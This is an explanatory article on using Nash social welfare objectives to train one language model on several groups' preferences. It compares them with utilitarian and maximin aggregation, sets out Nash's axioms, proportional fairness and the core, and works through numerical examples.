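# Nash social welfare objectives for aligning language models with several groups' preferences

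## What does it mean to train one language model on several groups' preferences?

Nash social welfare combines the interests of several parties into one number by multiplying together their gains from a decision. It is named after the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for parties who must agree on an outcome or keep the status quo. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language models, where the parties are groups of people who want different things from the same model and the decision is how to train it.

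People differ in what they want from a model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, in which preferences varied with the person and the context. The usual training method doesn't account for these differences, because it fits a single scale of better and worse to everyone's judgments.

### How a model learns from comparisons

For each prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and then draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Researchers call $\pi$ a policy. Preference training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a model already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers.

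The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. RLHF relies on judgments of concrete outputs because people are far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at describing it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

A pile of such choices is not yet something an algorithm can maximize. Developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

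$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is chosen 95%.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers can build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then training the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response would fit the choices equally well. The data therefore don't determine where the scale's zero is. Moving the zero doesn't change which language model maximizes a sum of the groups' rewards,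 but it can change which one maximizes their product.

With the reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that earns the most reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses is from the original model's, and it is zero when the two are the same. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If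 one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by about 2.7.

### What disappears when the comparisons are pooled

This procedure does not take into account who made each choice. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that the reward model is therefore fitted to an average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. A small group has little influence on this average, however much it stands to lose. In their demonstration with movie reviews, the majority cared almost only about positive sentiment, and a minority almost only about conciseness. The model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness entirely, although a review can easily be both positive and concise.

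Averaging the groups' preference probabilities also differs from averaging their rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Given unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to score each response freely, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

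*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what is lost when groups' preferences are pooled. Two parties of equal size judge three responses, A, B and C. Party 1's rewards for them are 1, 1/2 and 0, and party 2's are 0, 1/2 and 1. Between A and B, party 1 picks A 62% of the time and party 2 picks it 38% of the time, so the pooled figure is exactly 50%. The other two pairs cancel in the same way. The fitted reward is therefore the same for all three responses, and chance in sampling or tie-breaking may select A or C, which gives one party a reward of 0. If the developer keeps the party labels and fits two reward models, they show that B gives both parties 1/2.

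Pooling sometimes picks the compromise, though. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second group's rewards are the reverse, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. Pooled comparisons rank the medium summary first, with 50.3% of the choices against either extreme, even though its average reward is 1 and that of the long and short summaries is 4/3. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the alternatives that annotators see from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the two responses ranked above it. So pooling has no fixed bias for or against compromises. The curve-fitting determines how much of one group's satisfaction is traded for another's, without anyone having chosen that tradeoff.

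Applying a better formula to the same anonymous data would not fix this. Suppose each annotator contributes one comparison and the result is an even split. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may feel strongly one way and half the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that the data look identical in both cases, yet an objective that gives more weight to the worse-off would treat the two cases very differently. Developers need either group labels or multiple comparisons from the same person, and two per person are enough under mild conditions.

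### Group utility, gain and three objectives

Suppose, then, that the developer has a separate reward model $r_g$ for each of $G$ groups. The utility of group $g$ under a policy is the reward it can expect, averaged over prompts and responses:

$$U_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r_g(x,y)]$$

Each policy yields a list of $G$ utilities, and the developer has to decide which list is best. Pareto efficiency can rule out some of these lists. A policy is Pareto efficient when no other policy makes one group better off without making any other group worse off. In the example with A, B and C, the two utilities always add up to 1, so every policy is Pareto efficient and none can be ruled out.

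Because utilities are expectations, they are also defined for policies that randomize among responses. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time gives each party an expected utility of 1/2, the same as always answering B. Zhong and colleagues avoid this tie by considering only deterministic policies in this part of their analysis. A developer who prefers always answering B to randomizing between A and C needs a reason other than these utilities.

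One more ingredient is the disagreement point, a list $d = (d_1, \dots, d_G)$ of utilities from which to measure improvement. In bargaining theory $d_g$ is what party $g$ gets if the talks fail. For a language model, a natural candidate is what each group already gets from the reference policy. The gain of group $g$ is $U_g(\pi) - d_g$. The three main objectives are then:

$$\text{Utilitarian:} \quad \max_\pi \; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} U_g(\pi)$$

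$$\text{Maximin:} \quad \max_\pi \; \min_{g} \; U_g(\pi)$$

$$\text{Nash:} \quad \max_\pi \; \prod_{g=1}^{G} \big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big)$$

The Nash objective is maximized only over policies under which every group gains, since two losses would multiply to a positive number. Maximizing the product of the gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, $\sum_g \log(U_g(\pi) - d_g)$. Maximin is also called egalitarian or Rawlsian.

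An invented case shows how the three differ. Two groups each have a disagreement point of zero, and the developer can choose one of three policies or randomize among them.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 36 |
| Q | 12 | 5 | 8.5 | 5 | 60 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The utilitarian objective leads to P, maximin to R, and the Nash objective to Q. Going from R to Q doubles group 1's gain and costs group 2 a sixth of its own, which raises the product. Going on from Q to P adds half to group 1's gain and takes three fifths of group 2's, which lowers it. Percentages drive the Nash choice, where the average counts units. Nash derived the product from a short list of axioms, but it also has a place in a wider family. Zhong and colleagues present all three objectives as members of the isoelastic welfare functions,

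$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} v_g^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $v_g$ is the positive value that group $g$ receives. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the average, letting $\alpha$ go to 0 gives the geometric mean (which ranks policies exactly as the product does), and letting it go to minus infinity gives the minimum. All three count the groups equally, whatever their size. Zhong and colleagues call that a normative choice too.

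The disagreement point $d$ affects how the Nash product ranks policies, but not how the utilitarian objective ranks them, because subtracting a constant from a sum doesn't change the ranking. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a designer must specify but usually leaves implicit. The paper also defines the egalitarian solution by the smallest gain over this fallback, so that version of maximin depends on $d$ too.

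Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, which causes trouble when combining them across groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it scores each response using only the groups' rewards for that response and gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. They conclude that comparisons alone cannot support maximin or Nash aggregation, and they recommend the average. This conclusion holds for products of raw rewards but not for gains measured from the reference policy, because subtracting $U_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from $U_g(\pi)$ removes any arbitrary constant in $r_g$. Zhong and colleagues instead add a fixed constant to every party's reward, large enough to keep all values positive, and multiply these values rather than gains. They acknowledge that a different constant may change the best policy.

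Measuring from the reference policy has its own drawback, as the example with A, B and C shows. The utilities there always sum to 1, so whatever the reference policy is, no other policy can make both parties better off, and the Nash objective has no positive gains to multiply.

### Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium

A separate line of research goes by a confusingly similar name. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward model and train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy whose responses hold their own against those of any rival policy:

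$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium between two policies, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The game has no group utilities to multiply and no disagreement point.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because both deal with disagreement among people. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle: response 2 beats response 1, response 1 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 2. Standard RLHF settles on a single response, while the equilibrium spreads its probability almost evenly over all three. But the equilibrium is based on pooled preferences. In the example with A, B and C, every pooled comparison is a tie, so every policy is an equilibrium and the method gives no reason to choose B. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is the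 reference policy. The welfare guarantee that Halpern and colleagues report for the method also concerns average utility. Among rules that use only anonymous Bradley-Terry comparisons, one per annotator, none comes closer to the best average utility in the worst case.

Later work in this line keeps the same structure. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the players are competing policies, such as earlier versions of the model in training, not groups of people. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) skips training. It samples a set of responses from the reference policy, queries a preference model on every pair, and computes the equilibrium mixture among them. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places such methods under two-player games and Zhong and colleagues' work under "non-game" social welfare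 optimization.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) warns in a footnote that Nash welfare has little or nothing to do with Nash equilibrium. This is slightly too strong as theory. When two people bargain by taking turns making offers, the equilibrium of their game approaches Nash's bargaining solution as they become more patient, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recounts. But the warning is right for readers of the alignment literature, because the equilibrium methods for language models do not use this connection.

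### One policy for everyone

Each of the three objectives produces a single policy that all groups share. A developer could instead personalize the model by estimating each user's reward function and adapting the model to it, which would avoid much of the trade-off between groups. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a shared policy. The developer may not know which type of user is asking, and on some questions a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization may narrow what each user reads and reinforce the views they already hold.

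A shared policy can still adapt to what a user writes, for example by giving a short answer when asked for one. Conflict remains when the groups want different responses to the same prompt and the prompt does not reveal which group the user belongs to.

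## Why multiply the groups' gains instead of adding them?

Suppose two groups disagree about how a model should answer a prompt, and the model could give three responses. The disagreement point is the reference policy, which stays available and gives each group a gain of 0.

| Response | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
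| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

A has the largest sum, C the largest minimum and B the largest product. Lotteries don't change this. The sum for a lottery is an average of the sums for the responses in it, so it can't exceed 10. Group 2 never gets more than 3.5 from any response, so no lottery can lift the minimum above 3.5. For the product, suppose the model gives A with probability $p$ and B the rest of the time. The product of the expected gains is

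$$(6+3p)(3-2p) = 18 - 3p - 6p^2$$

which falls as soon as $p$ rises above 0. Mixing C into B with probability $q$ gives $18 - 4.5q - 1.25q^2$, which falls too. For every other lottery, one of these mixtures is at least as good for both groups.

As with policies P, Q and R earlier, the sum compares the groups' gains and losses in units, while the product compares them in percentages. When the policy changes from B to C, group 1 loses 2.5 units and group 2 gains half a unit, but group 1's loss doesn't affect the maximin choice.

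### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and asked what each should expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes. Each possible agreement is a point on a graph, with one person's utility on each axis and the no-agreement outcome at the origin. Because the two can also let a weighted coin choose between two agreements, every point on the straight line between those agreements is available too.

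He then imposed four conditions on the agreement:

- Efficiency: they don't settle on a point if another one would make both better off.
- Symmetry: if the graph looks the same after the two people swap places, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but not the one they would have chosen, they still choose it.

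Nash lists only three of these as assumptions about the bargain. Scale invariance comes from the utility theory he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a person's utilities represent their preferences among lotteries. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between the utilities of A and C. Doubling all three utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, so it should not affect a bargain.

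The proof is short, and the example above can illustrate it. Dividing group 1's gains by 6 and group 2's by 3 turns B into (1, 1), A into (1.5, 0.33) and C into (0.58, 1.17). This divides every product by 18, so B still has the largest.

All the available points now lie on or below the line where the two gains sum to 2. If one lay above it, a small step from (1, 1) toward that point would raise the product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. Nash encloses the available points in a square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side on that line.

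Suppose every point in the square were available. Symmetry would put the agreement on the diagonal, and efficiency would put it at (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points leaves (1, 1) in place, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the two parties still agree on it. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into B. The same steps work for every bargaining problem of this kind, so maximizing the product is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

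In Nash's own example, maximizing the product of the gains gives a different result from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack have nine goods between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

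If two people trading goods could also pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to its amount, Nash shows that they would choose the trades with the largest total gain and use cash to split it equally. Groups of users normally can't compensate each other for the way a model answers, so a developer has to choose between a larger total gain and a more even split.

Nash's theory concerns what rational people would agree to, and he read symmetry as equal bargaining skill. Groups of users don't negotiate over a model, so a developer who borrows his conditions is using them as standards of fairness, and each condition needs its own defense. Efficiency and symmetry are easy to defend, and independence of irrelevant alternatives is the hardest. Scale invariance is attractive when nobody knows how one group's reward units compare with another's.

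### From a bargain to a social welfare function

The proof also works for more than two parties. With $G$ groups, the rescaling sets every gain to 1, and the line becomes the plane on which the gains sum to $G$. The argument still requires lotteries and at least one policy under which every group gains.

Nash's solution only picks out a best point. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended it to a social welfare function, which ranks all the lotteries from best to worst. They measured everyone's welfare from an "origin" $x_0$, a state about as bad for everybody as one can imagine. They required the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, to treat people alike, to vary continuously, and to satisfy a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only one ranking meets their conditions, the one given by

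$$W(x) = \sum_i \log\big(u_i(x) - u_i(x_0)\big)$$

The formula is the Nash objective in logarithmic form, but its zero is a catastrophe, which is much worse than the reference policy, a model that has not yet had preference training. If the zero were 100 units below the reference policy for both groups, A would have the largest product, 109 × 101 = 11,009, against 10,918 for B. So Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem supports multiplying gains, but not any particular choice among A, B and C.

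### Proportional fairness

The link between the product and percentages takes one line of calculus. Let $g_i$ be group $i$'s gain under the policy with the largest product, and let $h_i$ be its gain under any other policy. Now mix the two, using the other policy with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Group $i$'s gain becomes $g_i + \varepsilon(h_i - g_i)$. As $\varepsilon$ rises from zero, the sum of the logarithms changes at the rate $\sum_i (h_i - g_i)/g_i$. If that rate were positive, the mixture would have a larger product than the supposed best policy. Therefore

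$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{h_i - g_i}{g_i} \le 0 \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{h_i}{g_i} \le 1$$

Each term on the left is the percentage change in one group's gain, so no alternative has a positive sum of these changes. This property is called proportional fairness, a term from research on sharing capacity in communication networks. In the example, moving from B to A changes the gains by +50% and −67%, which sum to −17%. Moving from B to C changes them by −42% and +17%, which sum to −25%.

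The converse also holds. If the ratios $h_i/g_i$ average at most 1, their product is at most 1, because the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. A policy that passes the percentage test against every alternative therefore has the largest product of gains. So anyone who accepts the test must also accept the Nash objective, even without accepting Nash's axioms.

The percentage argument relies on lotteries. Suppose a developer has two finished models, with gains of (10, 1) and (4, 2), and must deploy only one. The first has the larger product, 10 against 8, but switching to the second would change the gains by −60% and +100%, a sum of +40%, so the first model fails the test. The second fails it as well. If the developer can instead send each prompt to one of the models at random, the best mixture uses the first model with probability 2/3. The average gains are then 8 and 1.33, the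 product is 10.7, and the mixture passes. The argument therefore supports the product more strongly for training a policy that can randomize than for picking one of a few fixed models.

### What a share of the population guarantees

So far every group has counted equally. To account for size, a developer can multiply the logarithm of each group's gain by the group's share of the population, $w_g$, and maximize $\sum_g w_g \log(\text{gain}_g)$. If the members of each group all agree, this is the same as giving each person a separate factor in the product.

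Suppose 70% of people value only response X and 30% value only response Y. Everyone gets a gain of 1 from the response they value and 0 from the other. If the model gives X with probability $x$, the weighted Nash objective is $0.7\log x + 0.3\log(1-x)$. At its maximum, $0.7/x = 0.3/(1-x)$, so $x = 0.7$ and the model divides its answers 70/30. The utilitarian policy maximizes the average gain, $0.3 + 0.4x$, so it sets $x = 1$ and never gives Y. Maximin divides the answers 50/50.

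Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give a smaller example of the same pattern, in which two agents want one option and a third wants the other. A Nash objective gives the options probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the utilitarian objective gives 1 and 0, and minimizing inequality gives 1/2 and 1/2. The proportional result depends on weighting each group by its number of people. If the 70% and the 30% counted as two equal groups, the Nash lottery would also be 50/50.

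Proportional shares can protect every possible coalition at once, not just the two blocs. This idea is formalized by the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) defines the core for lotteries and traces the definition to work by Robert Aumann and Herbert Scarf. A coalition of $s$ of the $n$ people controls $s/n$ of the probability. It has an objection to a lottery if it can assign its share so that, however the rest is assigned, no member is worse off than under that lottery and at least one is better off. A lottery is in the core if no coalition has an objection. The whole population is itself a coalition, so every lottery in the core is Pareto efficient.

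In the 70/30 case, the minority can guarantee its members 0.3 by spending its share on Y, so it can object to the utilitarian policy, which gives them 0. The majority can guarantee its members 0.7, so it can object to maximin, which gives them only 0.5. The Nash lottery gives each bloc exactly what it could secure alone.

Proportional fairness explains why this works in general. Suppose a coalition of $s$ people did have an objection to the Nash lottery, and suppose the remaining probability went to the reference policy, which adds nothing to anyone's gain. The coalition's plan would then have to give each member a gain $h_i$ with $(s/n)\,h_i \ge g_i$, and more than that for at least one of them. Dividing by $g_i$ and adding up over the coalition gives

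$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{h_i}{g_i} > s \cdot \frac{n}{s} = n$$

But proportional fairness caps the sum over all $n$ people at $n$. If the plan leaves everyone outside the coalition at or above the disagreement point, their terms are nonnegative and can't bring the total back down, so the objection is impossible.

The condition about outsiders matters. Imagine one response that gives group 1 a gain of 10 and group 2 a loss of 10, and another that gives both a gain of 1. The Nash objective leads to the second response, even though group 1 could get a gain of 5 at group 2's expense by putting half the probability on the first. The objective protects a group's share of the possible gains, but it doesn't entitle any group to make others worse off than they were before training.

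The same test works for A, B and C if each group is treated as one party with half the probability. Group 1 can guarantee itself 4.5 by putting its half on A, and group 2 can guarantee itself 1.75 by putting its half on C. Response A gives group 2 only 1, and response C gives group 1 only 3.5, so only B leaves neither group with an objection. Maximin fails the test, as the sum does, because it takes a lot from group 1 to give group 2 a small benefit.

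*Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) calls the core the ultimate form of proportionality because it protects any demographic, including those that nobody named in advance. For a language model, this protection holds only if the product has a factor for each person. If a developer instead multiplies the average gains of a few named groups, the only possible coalitions are sets of those groups, so a minority scattered across several of them has no protection.

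Caiata and colleagues raise a different worry about compromises. In their example, two children both prefer the front seat of a car, then the back-right seat, then the back-left. If one always sits back-right while the other alternates between the front and the back-left, their average satisfaction may be equal, but only one ever sits in front. The researchers therefore multiply the parties' "decision shares" instead of their utilities. A party's decision share is the probability that the policy gives to its favorite option.

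That rule would never use B, since B is neither group's favorite. It would use A and C half the time each, giving the groups gains of 6.25 and 2.25. Both groups would do better with a lottery of 10% A and 90% B, which gives 6.3 and 2.8. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses to give the groups an equal voice. That may be right for choices where having a say matters in itself, but for most answers from a language model it seems odd to reject a compromise that both groups prefer.

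### When the sum and the minimum agree

The product is often described as a midpoint between the sum and the minimum, and a theorem makes this relationship more exact. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant points out that adding utilities requires a weight for each person and a common scale for everyone's utilities. Maximizing the minimum (maximin) also requires a common scale, along with a zero point for each person. He thinks there may be ways to settle the weights and zero points, but preferences alone don't supply the scale.

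He then proves that for any given weights and zero points, there is a scale on which the utilitarian and maximin objectives agree on the Nash solution, provided that lotteries are available and everyone can gain at once. This scale divides each group's gains by its gain under the Nash policy, so that every group gains exactly 1 under that policy. With equal weights, proportional fairness then implies that no policy has an average gain above 1, so the Nash policy is utilitarian. It is also maximin, because any policy that gave every group more than 1 would have an average gain above 1.

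| Response | Group 1, divided by 6 | Group 2, divided by 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.58 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 0.58 |

B now has both the largest sum and the largest minimum.

The Nash policy is the only one with this property if all groups must also end up with equal gains on the new scale. If maximin means only that the smallest gain is as large as possible, there can be other solutions with three or more parties. Garrabrant gives a case in which one person can get up to 1 whatever the other two receive. Shrinking that person's scale enough makes their gain always the smallest, so almost any division between the other two satisfies maximin. Every efficient division that gives both of them something is also utilitarian on some scale.

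The theorem is a reason to choose the product when nobody knows the right scale, but it is of little use to someone who does. The scale in the table counts one unit for group 2 as two units for group 1, and the only reason for that ratio is that it puts B at (1, 1). A developer with independent evidence that the two groups' units are equally important could reasonably keep the sum and choose A. The ratio doesn't have to be exactly two for B to win, though. B has the largest weighted sum whenever a unit for group 2 counts for between 1.5 and 5 units for group 1.

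### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives by imagining an agreement made in stages. If two people would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they should be willing to promise beforehand not to pursue some of the others. The promise leaves them with a smaller set but gives them no reason to change their choice.

Critics reply that an option can matter even if nobody chooses it, because it shows how much each side is giving up. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with monotonicity, and proved that these four axioms also lead to exactly one solution. Monotonicity requires that player 2 not end up with less when player 1's best possible outcome is unchanged and, for every level of utility player 1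 might demand, the most player 2 can get alongside it rises or stays the same.

*Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) summarizes their counterexample to Nash, which uses two bargaining problems. In the first, the options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and all lotteries among them. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). In the second, (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). For any payoff player 1 could demand, player 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and player 2's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

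Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, and makes this fraction as large as possible. In both problems each player's best outcome is 1, so the two get equal amounts, 0.75 each in the first problem and 0.77 each in the second. Player 2 therefore shares in the improvement.

A developer could face the same complaint. If a better base model widens the range of possible responses, retraining on the Nash objective may leave one group worse off than under the old model, even though more is now possible for that group. The objective allows this loss because the other group's percentage gain is larger, and it doesn't include what either group might have hoped for.

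The rival Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a drawback that is especially awkward for language models: it can change when a response the model would never give becomes unavailable. With A, B and C available, the highest possible gains are 9 for group 1 and 3.5 for group 2. The solution is a lottery with 21% A and 79% B, which gives each group 74% of its highest gain. If C became unavailable, group 2's highest possible gain would fall to 3, and the lottery would shift to 33% A and 67% B. Group 2's expected gain would drop from 2.58 to 2.33, even though the lottery never used C. The Nash solution would still be B.

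A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and each group's best outcome depends on the most extreme of them. Reward models are least reliable on these responses because people have seldom judged anything like them. An error in scoring one would change every group's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it would matter under the Nash objective only if the response scored well enough to pass the percentage test. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore has a practical advantage when the alternatives are so numerous and poorly measured, even though it may be doubtful as a principle of justice.

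With three or more groups, giving each group an equal fraction of its best gain can also waste gains. Suppose one response gives three groups gains of 1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1. No policy gives both of the first two groups more than half of their best gain, so the equal-fractions rule would limit the third group to half as well. Choosing each response half the time gives the third group its full gain without reducing anyone else's, and this policy maximizes the Nash objective. A developer could modify the equal-fractions rule to add such unused gains afterward, but the fractions would then no longer be equal.

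### Harsanyi's case for adding

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses it to justify average utility as the target for RLHF. The theorem assumes that each person has consistent preferences among lotteries, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and that society's preferences are consistent in the same sense and treat people alike. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of units and zero.

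Multiplying the groups' gains breaks the condition on society's preferences. Suppose there are two equal groups, one that values only X and one that values only Y. The product is 0 for always giving X or always giving Y, but 0.25 for a coin toss between them. Anyone with consistent preferences who is indifferent between X and Y must also be indifferent between either one and the coin toss. Adding the gains meets this condition, since the sum is 1 in all three cases.

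The usual reply is that society has a good reason to prefer the coin toss, because it gives both groups a chance. On this view, Harsanyi's condition is reasonable for one person's choices but wrong for choices that must be fair to several people. But once the coin has come up X, maximizing the same objective would mean tossing again. This is less of a problem for a language model than for a committee, because the developer fixes the probabilities in training and the model draws a fresh response for each prompt, so over many prompts both groups get some responses they prefer.

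A developer who maximizes the sum of the groups' gains can also choose the best answer to each prompt separately, but maximizing the product requires considering all prompts together. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the choice is between gains of (4, 0) and (1, 1) for the two groups, and on the second between (0, 4) and (1, 1). Maximizing the product separately on each prompt, with lotteries between answers allowed, gives each group an average gain of 1.33. Maximizing the product of the groups' average gains selects (4, 0) on the first prompt and (0, 4) on the second, which gives each group an average of 2. So the Nash objective lets each group get its preferred answer on the prompts it cares about most, provided that the developer applies it to averages over all prompts. The drawback is that the best answer to one prompt then depends on which other prompts users send,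 and how often.

A more serious objection is that multiplying gains can let a minority's small loss block a large gain for the majority. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which a response gives 70% of users a utility of 1 and the other 30% a negative utility, while another option gives everyone 0. If the minority's loss were only 0.1, the response's average utility would be 0.67, and adding would favor it. With the zero option as the disagreement point, the Nash objective rules the response out because some people would lose. Supporters of adding will see this as an unreasonable veto, while supporters of the bargaining approach will answer that nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off.

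Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it also leaves open how many units for group 1 equal one unit for group 2, and preferences alone don't show this. In the example, everything from A to C can have the largest sum under some exchange rate. Treating people alike determines the rate only once their utilities are on a common scale. If a trustworthy common scale exists, the case for adding is strong. Otherwise, the Nash objective is at its strongest, because an arbitrary choice of units can change which option has the largest sum but not which has the largest product.

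Harsanyi's and Nash's theorems both rely on utilities that describe preferences among lotteries. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities apply to definite outcomes instead. The same is true of Bradley-Terry rewards, which reflect how consistently people choose between definite responses, not which gambles they would accept. So neither theorem, as proved, settles how to combine such rewards. Proportional fairness and the core avoid this problem because they hold for whatever numbers go into the product. But whether a 50% rise in a group's measured gain makes its members 50% better off depends on the reward model.

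## What does invariance to reward scale protect against?

Each group has its own reward model, and training doesn't force the models to use the same scale. One might spread its scores between 0 and 1 and another between −20 and 20, even if the two groups care equally about the answers. Adding the scores would then give the second group far more influence. The Nash objective avoids this as long as the developer uses each group's reward model to compute both that group's utility and its entry in the disagreement point.

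### Why the units cancel

Suppose group $g$'s reward changes from $r_g$ to $c_g r_g + k_g$, where $c_g$ is positive. The group's utility changes in the same way under every policy, and so does its disagreement point once the developer recomputes it:

$$U'_g(\pi) = c_g U_g(\pi) + k_g, \qquad d'_g = c_g d_g + k_g$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $k_g$, so the new gain is $c_g$ times the old one. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a constant:

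$$\sum_g \log\big(U'_g(\pi) - d'_g\big) = \sum_g \log\big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big) + \sum_g \log c_g$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Each group can have its own $c_g$ and $k_g$. Weighting the groups by population doesn't change the best policy either, because the last term becomes $\sum_g w_g \log c_g$, which is still constant.

In the example with three responses, the groups' gains were (9, 1) from A, (6, 3) from B and (3.5, 3.5) from C. Multiplying group 2's reward by ten gives:

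| Response | Group 1 | Group 2, times ten | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 90 |
| B | 6 | 30 | 36 | 6 | 180 |
| C | 3.5 | 35 | 38.5 | 3.5 | 122.5 |

The utilitarian choice moves from A to C because group 2's rewards now dominate the sum. The maximin choice moves from C to A because group 1 now has the smaller reward under every response. The Nash choice is still B, so group 2 would gain nothing under that objective by exaggerating all its rewards tenfold.

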